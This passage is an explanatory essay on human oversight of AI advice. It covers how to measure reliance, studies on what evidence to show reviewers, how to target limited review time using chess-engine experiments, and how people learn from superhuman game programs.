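The clerk rejected bad advice on 10 applications but also rejected good advice on 15, and so made five fewer correct decisions than the system alone. If relative self-reliance stayed at 40%, the clerk would need to accept more than 80% of the good advice in the second row to beat the system.

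A firm that records only how often staff accept advice learns much less than one that also records whether the advice was right. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) mentions one simple warning sign, an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy. If a system is right 80% of the time and staff accept 90% of its answers, they accept at least ten wrong answers in every hundred. But an acceptance rate of exactly 80% doesn't show that staff accept the right answers. Someone who accepts 80 of every hundred answers at random will, on average, accept 16 wrong ones and reject 16 right ones.

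All these measures need a known right answer. Benk and Sokol raise a further problem, which is that advice can change what the user wants, and therefore the standard for judging the advice. A company's board might plan to expand abroad, then decide after several sessions with a system that it prefers higher margins at home. Counting how often the directors agreed with the system would not show whether they were right to change their goal.

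### What to show a reviewer

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how people use a fact-checking system that is better at the task than they are. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The system searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the confidence.

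The system was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was 62% or less, about 15% of the set, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority's answers for those sentences and the system's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

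This worked because the system's confidence was fairly well calibrated and people were better than the system on the sentences it found hard. The same approach would not have worked with KataGo's confidence, which gave no timely warning of a ring attack. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold after seeing results on the same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

The researchers then gave different groups of people different parts of the system's output. On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided people in this round were right 69.3% of the time. People who saw the full output, with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, were not significantly more accurate overall. A persuasive explanation helped them reach 84% when the system was right, but misled them when it was wrong, and they then did significantly worse than unaided people.

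Showing people only the search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3%. People who saw this evidence did better than unaided people when the system's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). The system can reach a wrong verdict by reasoning badly about useful sources, and people who see only the sources may reason about them better. Showing two opposing arguments neither helped nor misled people, possibly because they ignored the long text. When the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence and took majority votes, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%.

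The advantage did not last once the raters had practised. Unaided individuals were then right 82.7% of the time on the whole set. The evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full output made the raters significantly less accurate. A firm that tests an interface on new staff should therefore repeat the test once they know the job.

Other studies suggest that the form of help matters. Raees and Papangelis list several methods that improved reliance, including some that make people think harder before accepting the advice. Showing the system's uncertainty or explaining its answer with examples had no clear effect. Nearly all their studies tested lay people, though, and professionals with something at stake may behave differently.

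### Where to spend limited attention

Review time is scarce, and most correct outputs gain nothing from a second look. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured how much the timing of limited help matters. He set the chess engine Stockfish to play both sides of a game at a rating of 1,500, and let a full-strength version choose a few of White's moves. He wanted to measure the benefit of cheating, but the results also apply to a player allowed a little honest help.

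| Help given to White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random time | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random times | 0.585 |
| One move, when the immediate gain passes a fixed threshold | 0.656 |
| One move, when the gain is at least as large as waiting would offer | 0.705 |
| Two moves, timed in a similar way | 0.822 |

Each average comes from a million games. One well-timed move was worth more than five random ones and was equivalent to gaining about 140 Elo points.

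When the helper can choose only one move, the best rule compares two estimates. U is how much the expected final score would rise if the helper chose the move now, and V is the largest rise it could expect by waiting for a better moment. The helper acts if U ≥ V + θ, where θ is a small margin that Keren tuned by trial. A helper that uses a fixed threshold ignores V, so it can use its only intervention just before a much more important position.

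The players were weakened engines, not people, and a person might follow one brilliant move with a plan that wastes it. The helper was also far stronger than the player, whereas an overseer weaker than the system has to estimate where a review would help without being able to calculate the best answer.

Choosing which outputs to review by how much money a review would save, even as a rough estimate, can work better than choosing those the system is least sure of. Suppose a specialist catches half the errors in the orders they review. One order has a 20% chance of being wrong and an error would cost $500, so reviewing it saves $50 on average. Another has only a 2% chance of being wrong, but an error would cost $20,000, so reviewing it saves $200. The specialist should review the second order first, although the system is much more confident about it. If the specialist has time for only one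 review a week and a $200 case usually turns up by Friday, they should let a $50 case through on Monday. The firm should still review a few cases at random to check the system's own error probabilities, since the estimates depend on them.

### Learning from a stronger player

People can also become better reviewers by studying the system. Kasparov credits strong programs and large databases of games with producing much younger grandmasters. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster stood until 1991, and other players had beaten it another twenty times by 2010.

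Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found firmer evidence in the spread of early chess computers, which reached different players at different times. The computers helped players improve by substituting for human training partners, who were often scarce. But they did not make typically human mistakes, so players who trained with them did not learn to exploit those mistakes. A salesperson who practises negotiating with a program may be similarly unprepared for a nervous or stubborn customer.

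Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves played by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The moves got better after superhuman programs such as AlphaGo appeared, and players also tried more new ones. Some of the gain may come from memorising what the programs play, which a similar program would naturally grade highly. Any errors the program makes in grading also affect the results. A student who learned only from KataGo could pick up its mistaken confidence about ring-shaped groups of stones along with its good moves.

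In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people ideas that only AlphaZero had. They searched its network for patterns of internal activity that corresponded to ways of playing, and kept those that were rare in human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters attempted chess puzzles based on these patterns and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four then did better on new puzzles of the same kind. The sample was small, practice may account for some of the improvement, and AlphaZero's own choices served as the correct answers. Still, the experiment suggests that experts can learn something from a superhuman system without an explanation in words.

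Grandmasters study a position before they look at the answer, and a firm can ask its staff to do the same. For a sample of orders, the buyer would write down a quantity before seeing the system's, and the firm would compare both with actual sales. This takes a little time each week, but it gives the buyer practice and provides the initial answers needed to measure reliance. It would also show whether the buyer's own forecasts are getting worse, which the firm could easily miss if the buyer always saw the system's number first.
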